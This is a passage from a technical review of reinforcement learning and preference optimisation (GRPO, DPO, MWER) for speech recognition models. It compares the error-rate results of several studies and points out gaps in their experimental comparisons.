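A reward can also target the words users care about. Kong, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning*, gave their recogniser a short list of possible names and terms, some irrelevant. Their reward combined WER with a point for using a listed term only when the speaker had said it. Training with GRPO lowered the keyword error rate from 12.0% to 8.3% on film and television terms and from 15.9% to 11.2% on medical ones. Each test set has only 240 utterances, most of which were chosen because recognisers had failed on them.

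### Rejected transcripts for DPO

DPO needs a rejected transcript for each correct one, and three studies obtained theirs in different ways. In *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs*, Nguyen, Won and colleagues (2026) studied speech that switches between English and Mandarin. Recognisers built on language models often translate such speech into one language when asked to transcribe it, an error that a classical lattice would hardly ever contain. The researchers had another language model, Qwen3-32B, translate all or part of each correct transcript and used the translations as rejected outputs, which gave them about 100,000 pairs.

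All three recognisers they trained improved on all four test sets. Phi-4-multimodal's error rate, counted in English words and Chinese characters, fell from 71.0% to 7.4% on recordings made in the same way as most of the training data. On SEAME, a corpus of natural conversations, it fell only from 70.0% to 61.1% on one test set and from 52.0% to 46.6% on the other. They did not test fine-tuning on the correct transcripts alone. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, such fine-tuning produced most of DPO's gain, so the translations may have contributed little here too.

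Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, used DPO to train a recogniser on its own errors. The recogniser reads its transcripts of the previous sentences as context, so one mistake can lead to others. They used it to transcribe the training set, kept the utterances with a WER above 20%, and paired each bad transcript with the correct one. With two sentences of context, DPO lowered the WER on recorded talks from 5.47% to 5.17%, while more fine-tuning on the same utterances raised it to 6.10%. When they replaced the context with unrelated sentences, the WER was 7.93% before DPO and 5.63% after.

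This is the best evidence of the three that rejected transcripts help, but the comparison gives DPO an advantage. The researchers trained DPO as a separate set of small weight changes and applied them at a quarter of their strength when transcribing. The WER was 8.4% at half strength and 53.3% at five-eighths, which they describe as over-optimisation. They report no similar adjustment for the extra fine-tuning, and they appear to have chosen the strength from results on the test recordings.

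*Enhancing Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Bifocal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of rejected example on one audiovisual recogniser. Some were altered transcripts. Others kept the correct transcript but damaged the audio or video, which trained the model to assign the transcript a higher probability when the recording was intact. The table gives the WER on instructional videos (How2) and on noisy recordings from head-mounted cameras (Ego4D).

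| Rejected example | How2 | Ego4D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 59.9% |
| Sound-alike words from a dictionary | 10.4% | 62.4% |
| Sound-alike words chosen by ChatGPT | 9.5% | 59.8% |
| ChatGPT's imitation of errors on casual speech | 10.8% | 59.0% |
| ChatGPT's imitation of errors from ignoring the video | 9.7% | 59.3% |
| Correct transcript, important words masked in the audio | 9.4% | 59.2% |
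| Correct transcript, flipped video | 9.7% | 59.3% |
| Correct transcript, randomly cropped video | 12.1% | 61.5% |
| Mixture | 9.3% | 59.2% |

Training with poor rejected examples gave worse results than no preference training. A cropped picture often still shows everything the model needs, so the loss lowers the probability of a correct transcript for a good input. Masking the audio worked almost as well as the full mixture. The derivation of DPO also does not cover these input pairs, because the normaliser $Z(x)$ does not cancel when the two inputs differ.

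None of the three studies compares a recogniser's own errors with invented ones.

### The missing comparison with MWER

No published study appears to have compared MWER with GRPO or DPO by training the same recogniser under matched conditions. Gao, Li and colleagues say in their introduction that they compare MWER and GRPO, but they report recognition results only for versions of GRPO. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) notes that GRPO with a WER reward becomes similar to MWER, as the formulas imply, but does not test whether the remaining differences matter.

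GRPO and MWER can differ greatly when groups are small. *Diarization-Guided Qwen-ASR Adaptation for Multilingual Two-Speaker Conversational Speech* (2026) describes GRPO with only two samples per utterance. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the better sample +1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by one error or fifty. This keeps only which sample is better, as in DPO, whereas MWER also keeps the size of the gap.

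*The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* comes closest to a direct test. Four versions of MWER training each raised the WER of an already well-trained recogniser by 6 to 9 points. GRPO-style clipping of the updates reduced the damage but did not reverse it. The paper attributes this to a lack of signal, because always choosing the best candidate on the training data would have lowered the WER by only 0.007 points. But a second recogniser, with 106 times as much room for improvement, also got slightly worse.

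The paper's loss gives every candidate equal weight, which may be part of the problem. Suppose the correct transcript has a probability of 0.98 and two others, with one error each, have probabilities of 0.01 each. Ordinary MWER pushes each wrong transcript down by about 0.01. With equal weights the push is 0.33, and it does not shrink as the transcript becomes less probable.

A proper comparison would train MWER, GRPO and DPO on the same samples from the same starting model, tune each learning rate, and add GRPO's division by the standard deviation, clipping and KL penalty one at a time. Repeating it with noisy transcripts would show whether robustness to transcript errors is specific to GRPO. Judging by the formulas, it probably isn't, because MWER also subtracts an average error count, so a label error that no hypothesis contains cancels there too. The noisy test would have to omit the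 likelihood term that many MWER recipes add, because that term trains the model on every word of the label, including the wrong ones.
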